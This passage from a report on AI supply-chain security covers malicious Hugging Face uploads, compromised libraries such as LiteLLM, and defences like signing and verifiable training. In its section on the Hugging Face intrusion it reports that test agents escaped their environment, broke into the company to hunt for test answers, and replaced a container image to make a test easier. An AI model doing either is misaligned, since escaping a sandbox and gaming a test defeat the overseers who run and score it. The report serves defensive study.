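Pluto Security warned against counting downloads as infections, but it found signs of victims. Nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, started mining cryptocurrency for the attacker at the same time and stopped about six minutes later. The attacker's main account had received the equivalent of about $5,000.

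A similar case had occurred in March 2026. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen2 model that consisted only of a small pickle file giving an attacker control of the computer. The file had 108 downloads in three days and is one of the two that Ali and Case describe as real-world malware.

### Why the counts differ

Survey results depend most on how a malicious file is defined. Digregorio and colleagues cite an April 2025 count by the security company Protect AI, which scanned 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The flagged models make up about 3.7% of the total, nearly 300 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found. The two figures are compatible because a suspicious feature is often harmless.

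False alarms from scanners are common. Qin and colleagues tested PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them. Most of these files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, so they may not be typical. But the sample also included 21 files from popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless.

Even a much better scanner would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 files are malicious, and a scanner catches all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the files it flags will be malicious.

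Demonstrations by security researchers also raise the counts, and they can be hard to tell from attacks. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier scan in which many of the flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests that researchers had made them. Ten of the 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found came from one account, whose owner labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them. These models still connected to outside servers when loaded.

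A scan covers only what is online that day, so earlier removals lower its count. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories from an AI-run upload campaign two days before Malspark's scan, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). But removing a repository doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded, or those on other sites and inside companies.

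Download counts are a poor measure of harm. In May 2026, an imitation of an OpenAI model recorded about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and became the top trending model on Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reported suspicions that someone had inflated the numbers to make the model look trustworthy. Download counts can also understate exposure, because a company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face, as Ant Group does, may download a file once and distribute it to many employees.

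Survey results also depend on the definition of a model repository. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 pages on Hugging Face that advertised malicious software as tools for cheating in video games. These were Spaces, which normally host AI demonstrations but can hold ordinary web pages. The same accounts had 201 model repositories, some with copies of the advertisements and others empty. Including all of these would make a survey's count far higher but reveal little about the danger of loading a model.

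### The rate of known malicious repositories

Malspark's result gives a rate of

5 / 3,273,389 ≈ 0.00015%, or about 1 in 655,000

Most of those repositories contain no GGUF files, so they could not have contained this kind of malicious file. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Counting only those raises the rate to about 1 in 45,000. The table compares the surveys that confirmed their findings or examined the suspicious files individually.

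| Survey | Items examined | Malicious | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, GGUF models, 2024 | 116,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, models, 2024 | 705,991 | 91 | 12.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, datasets, 2024 | 176,386 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Hodgkinson, GGUF models, 2026 | 156,838 | 0 | 0 |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026 | 77,974 | 23 | 29.5 |
| Ali and Case, Hugging Face only, 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 39.0 |
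| Düzgün, all model repositories, 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 0.15 |

The higher rates in the two studies that ran models don't show that the problem grew after 2024. One study covered only PyTorch and Keras files, whose formats can often run code, and the other covered only recent uploads, which Hugging Face had less time to remove.

Malspark's rate is a lower bound on the share of repositories that are malicious. The scan looked for malicious templates and hidden data in GGUF files, so it was not designed to find harmful Python code like that in the Qwen2 imitations. Adding those 31 repositories and the 13 from the AI-run campaign to Malspark's five gives 49 known cases between September and November 2026. This count still excludes undiscovered cases, including any in repositories that outsiders can't open. Zhao and colleagues had to exclude about 55,000 models, 7% of those listed, because access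 was restricted.

The rate of real attacks is less certain because some of the known malicious files are demonstrations. If only two of Ali and Case's 41 files were real malware, the rate on Hugging Face would fall from 39 to about 2 per 100,000.

These surveys covered files that attack a computer or add instructions to a prompt, but not backdoors in the weights, so a model trained with malicious loss code or prepared to misbehave after quantization would normally count as harmless in all of them.

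## Compromised libraries and other recorded incidents

Attackers can also tamper with a library that people already use, which lets them reach even those who never download a stranger's model. Between December 2022 and October 2026, they did this to users of PyTorch, the image-recognition library Ultralytics and, twice, LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models.

### How one library reaches many systems

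Python developers usually install libraries with a program called pip, which downloads them from PyPI. A project's list of dependencies often gives a minimum version instead of an exact one. Suppose a photo-sorting program needs library A in version 2.0 or later, and A needs library B in version 1.4 or later. If an attacker publishes a malicious B 1.5, anyone who then installs the photo program will get B 1.5 automatically, even if the program's developer has never heard of B.

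Libraries are often installed automatically. Many companies have build systems that set up a clean computer, reinstall every dependency and test the software each time a developer changes the code. These systems may also hold the passwords for publishing new versions, so a malicious library that runs there can help an attacker take over other libraries.

The malicious code can run at different moments. Some packages run it while pip installs them, and others run it on import, when a program loads the library. Python also reads certain configuration files every time it starts, and a package can add one that contains code. That code then runs alongside every Python program on the computer, including programs that never use the library, so a developer can't rule out harm by showing that nobody used it.

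### PyTorch and Ultralytics

In December 2022 an attacker got malicious code to PyTorch users without breaking into PyTorch's systems. PyTorch's nightly version, an experimental daily release, needed a library that the maintainers kept on their own package index. The attacker uploaded a malicious library with the same name to PyPI, and pip installed that copy instead. Anyone who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious library, which had more than 2,300 downloads.

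The code collected details of the computer, keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to the attacker. It ran only when the package was imported, which PyTorch did not do by default, so there were probably far fewer victims than downloads. The maintainers learned of the package on 30 December and renamed their own library. The attacker claimed to be a security researcher.

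In December 2024 an attacker compromised the Ultralytics library by exploiting a flaw in how its build system handled code changes proposed by strangers. The system published two malicious versions. The first stayed on PyPI for about twelve hours and the second for about one. Two more followed on 7 December, apparently through a publishing password that the maintainers had not revoked after the first attack. The malicious versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Users noticed that the published package did not match the public source code. The library had been downloaded about 60 million times, but only people who installed or updated it while a malicious version was available were exposed.

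### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to models from many companies. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that LiteLLM therefore tends to hold the most valuable keys in a company's AI systems. It also handles the messages between an application and its models, so malicious code inside it could in principle read or change them.

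*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the LiteLLM maintainers' account of the first attack, traces it to Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's build system did not require a specific version of Trivy, and at some point it installed a compromised copy. Every step of the build shared one environment, which contained long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The maintainers believe the attackers got those passwords through the compromised scanner.

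The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. The maintainers found no malicious code in the main copy of their source code on GitHub, so a user who read it there would have seen nothing wrong.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the malicious code in the first of the two versions ran when a program imported LiteLLM's gateway component, while the code in the second could also run whenever Python started. Both versions collected passwords, login keys and cloud credentials. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), users of the official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because that image specified an exact version of each dependency.

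A bug exposed the attack by making the malware start copies of itself in an endless loop until the computer crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Trend Micro thinks that better-written code would have gone on stealing passwords unnoticed. Willison (2026) describes how one developer used the AI assistant Claude to inspect a fresh download in an isolated environment. Claude confirmed that it contained the malicious code and suggested reporting it to PyPI's security team.

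A group called TeamPCP ran the campaign, which also spread through several other software-sharing services. Trend Micro found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and hit LiteLLM because of the developer tools LiteLLM used. Australian police have since charged two alleged members of the group.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

Wang (2026) gives the maintainers' account of the second attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. It began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon removed the file and decided to revoke the keys in it, but never revoked the master key.

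On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed access to GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, so the team had given them a token belonging to the owner of the whole organisation. The attacker used this token to steal tokens from two engineers.

The attacker then tried to make LiteLLM's release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. Nobody approved the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the approval rule. Publishing a release normally required an engineer and a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week the team had relaxed this requirement so that any two engineers could publish, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

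The result was a malicious release, version 1.107.0, which LiteLLM acknowledges its own pipeline built, signed and published. According to Cornelißen, it was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. Infected container images remained available until 14:20. Wang says the team discovered the compromise just before 13:00. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

LiteLLM's first report said the attacker had to overcome "multiple independent security controls". Wang's later account suggests they were much less independent, because an owner's token was enough to remove the restrictions on a release. Wang thinks the attacker used the engineers' tokens mainly to attract less attention.

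Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware stole credentials through Python's startup files and loaded further code from a remote server. As in March, the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. According to Cornelißen, it collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and tokens for AI programming tools. Endor Labs' *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* reports that the malware also took the keys LiteLLM had stored for AI companies' services.

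Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Over 104 minutes, that is more than 470 a minute, which suggests that automated systems made many of them. Martin's estimate that the attack hit tens of thousands of users may therefore be too high. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

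Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models each account could use. Wiz compares this to earlier cases of "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. Wang found that the attacker's searches inside LiteLLM's own systems concentrated on tokens for using AI models, which also fits LLMjacking.

### Other packages

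Attackers also compromised the Python library for Mistral, a French AI company. On 11 May 2026, Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including version 2.4.6 of Mistral's library. A later *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) explains that the malware ran on import. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the library.

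*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used Hugging Face only for storage, keeping malware there and putting stolen data in private datasets. Companies that work with AI often allow connections to Hugging Face, so this traffic may look normal. The package was not an AI library, and the report describes no interference with any model.

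### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems through the software that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws and run code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

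Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) corrects one detail. The first flaw made the server return its own files, including passwords, but did not run code. The second flaw did run code, through a template in the dataset's configuration. This resembles the 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, where the malicious template came with a model.

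Hugging Face said from the start that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not know which model was behind it. The models belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents escaped from their test environment and reached the internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them, though nobody had told them to attack the company.

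Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July. Its staff used AI to analyse them, which took hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves.

In its first statement, the company reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or demonstrations, and said it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. According to the later account, the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. No other public models, datasets or packages were affected.

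These are Hugging Face's findings about its own systems, but it worked with outside investigators, and OpenAI's separate reconstruction is broadly consistent with them. OpenAI adds that the agents came close to Hugging Face's software supply when they changed a private code repository and proposed that the company adopt the change. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any release. The agents also wrote to public datasets, but to store stolen data and pass on instructions rather than to alter what a model would learn.

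Inside OpenAI, an agent also replaced a trusted container image in an internal store with one of its own to make its test easier to solve. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the replacement. If one had, the test would have measured the agent's ability to tamper with the test. OpenAI first connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, a week after the recorded activity there ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

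### An agent that exposed its operator's keys

According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the software security company JFrog found a case in November 2026 in which a person had apparently set an AI agent to attack on purpose. On 24 November, a new Hugging Face account published what looked like a small Llama model. Instead of weights, the repository contained code for stealing credentials, which could run through custom Python files, pickle files or the chat template. PyTorch's restricted loading mode would have blocked the pickle files, and a sandbox would have blocked the template.

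Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it. As designed, it published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face, including the agent's key for OpenAI's service, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the attacker was an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4. The leaked tasks showed that ARTEX was also operating a server for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords).

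The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published another under a new name, with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. This model's code searched for the settings of a particular kind of system for running models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. JFrog found no sign of a victim other than the agent itself, and nobody has identified the person directing it.

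### What the attackers did

The table compares these incidents with four from earlier sections. A dash means that the published accounts report no such result.

| Incident | Credentials or data | Computing time | Model's training | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, December 2022 | Stolen | – | – | – |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | – | Used for mining | – | – |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | – | – | – | Changed |
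| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen | – | – | – |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | Remote control of the computer | – | – | – |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stolen | – | – | – |
| Qwen2 imitations, October 2026 | – | Used for mining | – | – |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Stolen | Access to AI models tested | – | – |
| ARTEX agent, November 2026 | Only its operator's | – | – | – |
| GGUF templates, November 2026 | Attempted | – | – | Changed |

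No account reports that an attacker altered what a model learned. Two attackers changed a model's answers. One did so only to infect computers, in the GGUF case that ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) also describes. The other, the xAI employee who rewrote Grok's prompt, is the only attacker who seems to have cared about the answers themselves, and already had access to the company's systems.

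### Lack of interest or lack of detection?

One explanation is that attackers have shown little interest in how models behave. Stolen credentials are useful whatever the victim's software does, and mining pays immediately. To profit from changing a model, an attacker would usually have to know who relies on it and for what. The code in these attacks fits this explanation. The malicious PyTorch dependency searched the user's home folder and did not specifically target models. In October 2026, the LiteLLM attacker did want AI models, but to use them rather than change them.

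The other explanation is that a change to a model would be harder to notice. Mining slows a computer down, and using stolen credentials leaves traces. The March attack on LiteLLM was discovered because it crashed machines. But the malicious loss code that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested left the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, so a developer would have little reason to look further.

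An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose attackers carried out ten thefts and ten changes to models, and that defenders find 90% of thefts but 1% of the changes. They would expect to find nine thefts. The probability that they would find none of the changes is

(1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

A record that contained only thefts would therefore be unsurprising even if both kinds of attack were equally common. Nobody knows the real rates.

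The first explanation is convincing for the parts of these attacks that investigators have examined. They took the malicious packages apart and found code for theft or mining, so we need not assume a second, hidden purpose. The explanation is less certain for the October 2026 incident, because the malware could load code that the package did not contain. The record contains very little evidence either way about undiscovered attacks.

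### Logs and rebuilt models

LiteLLM's users were advised to assume that their credentials had been stolen and to change every password and key that an affected computer could reach. That is the right response to theft, but it would not repair a model trained or converted on the same computer.

To check whether a compromised library altered training, a developer would first need a list of the exact library versions on each machine and the times when that machine trained a model. Anything trained while a malicious version was present would be suspect. The developer could then replay part of the training with clean copies of the libraries and compare the weights. Matching weights would show that this part of the training had not been altered. A difference would suggest interference, though an ordinary bug in one of the libraries could also cause it.

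Retraining would not reveal answers altered outside the weights. With a gateway such as LiteLLM, the most useful evidence would be records from both sides of the gateway. If an application logs a request of eight tokens and the model provider logs thirty, something in between may have added an instruction. The application could legitimately be using a chat template or a standing instruction, so an investigator would need the text of both requests, not just their lengths. Investigators can also compare the answer the provider sent with the one the user received.

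Those logs would have to be on a system the malware could not reach. Most companies also delete detailed logs after a while, partly because they contain private conversations. But an investigator may need to look back several months. The attack on LiteLLM, for example, depended on a key exposed almost five months earlier.

Investigators could compare the fingerprints of public files on a platform such as Hugging Face with those of copies that other organisations, such as Ant Group, downloaded before the intrusion. A mismatch would identify files that need an explanation, but it would not prove an attack, because publishers also update their models.

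## Provenance, signing and other defences of the whole pipeline

Comparing fingerprints after an intrusion works only if someone recorded the genuine ones beforehand and kept them out of the attacker's reach. Signatures, build records and inventories provide such protected records for many components at once. Other defences limit what a malicious component can do, or check that training followed its stated procedure. Each defence can prove only a narrower claim than that the model is safe.

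### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A toy version could multiply each number in a file by its position and add the results. A file with the numbers 4, 1 and 7 would have the hash 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 27. Changing the 1 to a 2 gives 29, so a user who compared the hashes would notice the change. But an attacker could substitute the numbers 6, 0 and 7, which also give 27. Cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256 prevent this in practice, because nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

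A hash is useful only if the user has the genuine value. Someone who can replace a model file on a website can usually also replace the hash listed beside it. Digital signatures address this with a pair of keys. The publisher uses a private key to calculate a signature from the hash, and anyone can check that signature with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, applied this to models with a signing tool, announced in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list. The files can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets. The user recalculates the hashes,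 compares them with the list and checks the signature. If even one character in the tokenizer's table has changed, verification fails.

A publisher who signs only the weights loses most of the benefit of signing. An attacker could swap "yes" and "no" in the tokenizer or add an instruction to the chat template, and the weights would still pass the signature check.

Publishers can also lose or leak a private key. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore, a widely used signing system, reduces this risk by tying each signature to an online account and recording it in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, signed models automatically during upload with a short-lived certificate for the uploader's account.

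The case study's claim that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor is true only if users or the site check who signed it. The accounts behind the Qwen2 imitations could have put valid signatures on their malicious repositories.

Adoption of model signing is limited. NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, has integrated OpenSSF's format, but Chainguard's *The maturity gap in ML pipeline infrastructure* (early 2026) found signed models on only a few platforms and noted that machine learning frameworks did not encourage signing. Chainguard sells secured software, so it has an interest in pointing out such gaps. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models.

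### What happens when someone converts a signed model

Suppose a publisher signs a list of three files, with hashes shortened here to four characters:

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Weights | 8f3a |
| Tokenizer | 27c1 |
| Chat template | b094 |

A volunteer quantizes the weights and packs everything into one GGUF file. Its hash, 51d6, is not on the publisher's list, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover the file people will run. Fine-tuning has the same effect. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current methods require developers to measure the whole model again even after a small update.

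The volunteer could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a signature would prove only who made the file, since a dishonest volunteer can validly sign a tampered one. To connect the new file to the original, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same result.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Of these, 198 contained a usable model file, and none recorded the full software environment that produced it. The GGUF format has no field for this information. Only 19 repository descriptions named the version of the conversion program. By contrast, volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux system, and get identical files.

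Often only a little information is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by the same volunteer. With only the published description, they reproduced one. After adding a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs, and five on an ARM processor. One value of the compiler setting removed most of the differences between processors, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested.

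An exact match shows that the volunteer converted the weights faithfully, but not that the weights were harmless. It would therefore not stop the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which a faithful conversion activates hidden behaviour. It also doesn't prove that the template and tokenizer are genuine, because Liu and Tsai took both from the volunteer's file. A user would have to compare them with the original publisher's copies.

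### When an attacker controls the signer

A signature is trustworthy only if no one but the legitimate publisher can produce it. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account or build system can produce valid signatures for malicious files, as happened when LiteLLM's pipeline signed version 1.107.0. The public log may help a publisher discover unintended signatures, but only after they have been made.

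Build provenance is a record of how a file was built. It typically identifies the source code, the build process and the hash of the result. The best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Level 1 requires the publisher to provide this record, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build and keep the signing key away from the build's own code.

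A provenance record can expose an attack that an ordinary signature can't. If an attacker makes a build service fetch code from an unfamiliar repository, an accurate record will show that repository, and users who accept only builds from the usual one can reject the release. But someone has to set and enforce that rule. The record also doesn't help if the attacker controls the service that writes it or puts malicious code in the usual repository.

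For models, a complete record would include the training data and code. Working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, OpenSSF plans to add details such as data sources and hardware to its signatures. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes the goal of tamper-proof records for machine learning. Most publishers disclose far less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 Hugging Face models and found that the metadata included a base model for 29.6% of them and training datasets for only 7.1%.

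### Inventories

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. It doesn't prevent attacks, but when researchers find a flaw in a library such as Diffusers, a company with accurate inventories can quickly find every system that uses the library.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what such an inventory should contain for AI. Its seven groups of entries cover the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The entries include a hash of the weights or other model files, the software dependencies and the type of tokenizer. Editing a tokenizer's vocabulary doesn't change its type, so a company concerned about tampering would need to record a hash of the tokenizer file too.

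The list also calls for the inventory to carry its author's signature. The signature protects the inventory from later changes but doesn't make its contents true. In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that the two main inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document a model's history but provide no cryptographic way to verify it.

### Pinned versions, waiting periods and isolation

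Pinning a dependency means requiring an exact version, preferably with its hash, so that a new release can't enter a build automatically. It works only if the chosen version is clean. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image in March 2026, although the attack began with an unpinned security scanner.

A waiting period gives other people time to find malicious code before a company adopts a new release. Chainguard recommends both measures but gives no measured effect for either. Recorded attacks allow a rough estimate of how long a wait would need to be. The malicious LiteLLM releases and the first malicious Ultralytics release each stayed on PyPI for about twelve hours or less, so a one-day wait would have kept them out. The malicious PyTorch dependency was available for about five days, so a company would have had to wait nearly a week to avoid it.

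This estimate is too favourable, because it includes only attacks that someone discovered. Waiting works less well if everyone does it and nobody examines new releases in the meantime. It also delays security fixes, so companies need a way to install those sooner.

Isolation limits the damage when these precautions fail. A company can open unfamiliar files on a machine with no stored passwords or internet access, and give each program only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. These measures don't depend on recognising the attack, but they don't protect the model itself from malicious code, as the attack by Li, Zhou and colleagues showed.

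Here too, the published figures measure exposure rather than attacks prevented. In January 2026, Chainguard counted 161 known vulnerabilities in the 269 software packages of a standard PyTorch container image. Its own image, which it presents as a safer alternative, had 3 vulnerabilities in 132 packages. Removing unneeded software is sensible, but many of the 161 vulnerabilities may have been impossible to exploit in normal use.

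### Attestation by secure hardware

Remote attestation lets customers of a commercial AI service check which program runs the model, even though they can't hash the files on its server. When the server starts the program, a protected part of its processor calculates the program's hash. The customer sends a random number, and the processor returns a report containing the number and the hash, signed with a key that the processor's manufacturer controls or certifies. The random number prevents the service from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expected.

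The attestation report identifies the running program but does not show whether it is safe. It covers only what the processor measured. If the processor measured the serving program and the weights but not the chat template, the service can still change the template without the report showing it.

Attestation depends on the hardware's key staying secret. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, warn that customers lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one graphics processor (GPU). Secure hardware also runs more slowly. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues) calls secure hardware an "important but incomplete trust boundary", because recent research has found attacks on AI programs running inside it.

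Some services sign individual outputs instead. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google attach signatures so they can later confirm that a tool call or piece of reasoning came from their own model and hasn't been altered. Outsiders can't use these signatures to verify which model made the call. The paper estimates that regulators could get other companies to adopt such signing within 6 to 12 months, but says that a version outsiders can verify still needs a specification. The signatures wouldn't reveal tampering that happened before the service signed the output.

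### Proof-of-Learning

None of these measures shows that a developer's training run followed the stated procedure. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to check this. Its main aims were to help developers prove they had trained a model themselves and to catch faulty or dishonest computers in a shared training run.

The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the order of the examples and hashes of the data. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training between one saved copy and the next, and accepts the result if

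distance(repeated weights, recorded weights) < δ

The tolerance, δ, is needed because honest training on different hardware gives slightly different weights. If the recorded weight is 2.1800, the repeated one is 2.1803 and δ is 0.001, the verifier accepts the step, but it would also have accepted a false record of 2.1810.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that it could take much less. Their forgeries exploited the tolerance that verifiers allowed for hardware differences and the way verifiers chose which steps to check. The problem is hard to fix because nobody can predict exactly how those differences affect training, so a verifier can't set a tolerance that accepts every honest run and rejects every forgery. Fang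 and colleagues concluded that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

### Making arithmetic repeatable

An alternative is to remove the rounding differences between GPUs, so that the verifier needs no tolerance. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different GPU models divide them differently. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, even when the software, data order and seed are the same.

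Srivastava and colleagues had both the trainer and an auditor calculate with extra digits and then round. This removes most differences between their results, but not when a result is close to a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

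With this method, three types of GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Exact equality also makes disputes easy to settle. If the final weights differ, the two sides can compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part where the difference arose, and so on. With 1,024 saved copies from each side, ten comparisons are enough to find the first pair that differs. But the auditor has to repeat the whole training run first, which few could afford for a large model.

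### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, describes a cheaper test. A model briefly becomes better at predicting examples it has just seen. The researchers measure this as

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on the example being tested

If a trainer claims to have used certain documents between two saved copies of the model, memorisation of those documents should jump between the first copy and the second. There is no such jump if the trainer invented the second copy or skipped the documents. The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1% of the examples would take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

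The test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating a suspicious part of the training can reveal such data, but the researchers acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount added to a few parts of the run. They also acknowledge that it can't yet detect inserted backdoors. These are serious gaps, given that Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. The method requires the trainer to disclose its data, code and weights to the verifier, and it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

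*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma) targets undeclared data directly. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates. If it replays 1% of them and the trainer has falsified k, the chance that the replays miss all of them is

(1 − 0.01)ᵏ

When 1% of updates are replayed at random, the chance of missing every falsified update is 99% if there is one, 37% if there are 100 and less than 1% if there are 500. In tests at this replay rate, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning. These tests spread the data evenly over the run, which favours random checks. For a model with 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

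The scheme's main weakness is its assumption that the trainer can't alter or imitate the disguised program that signs the record, even though the program runs on a computer the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. Their proofs assume a stronger cryptographic method than the fast version uses.

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but applies it to the gradients (the slopes that determine each update) instead of the weights. The researchers set the tolerance by comparing honest runs on ten GPUs. The system blocked every attack they tried on language and image models, including one designed to stay within the tolerance. That attack got past both Proof-of-Learning and Choi and colleagues' method in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation.

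OVIG relies on a committee of verifiers with an honest majority, and it doesn't cover tampering with the optimiser's stored state. Like other replay methods, it can't show that the declared procedure was sound.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or weights and without anyone repeating the calculation. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for training a neural network. These proofs need neither trusted hardware nor an honest committee, but they take a great deal of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the last.

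Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about nine months. zkDL takes under a second per update, but *Training Witnesses* notes that this figure is for a model with only 10 million weights.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with fine-tuning methods that change only a small adapter. It also describes narrower proofs, such as one that the trainer used differentially private training. Such a proof could expose malicious model code that had secretly turned off the privacy protection.

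### Official guidance and law

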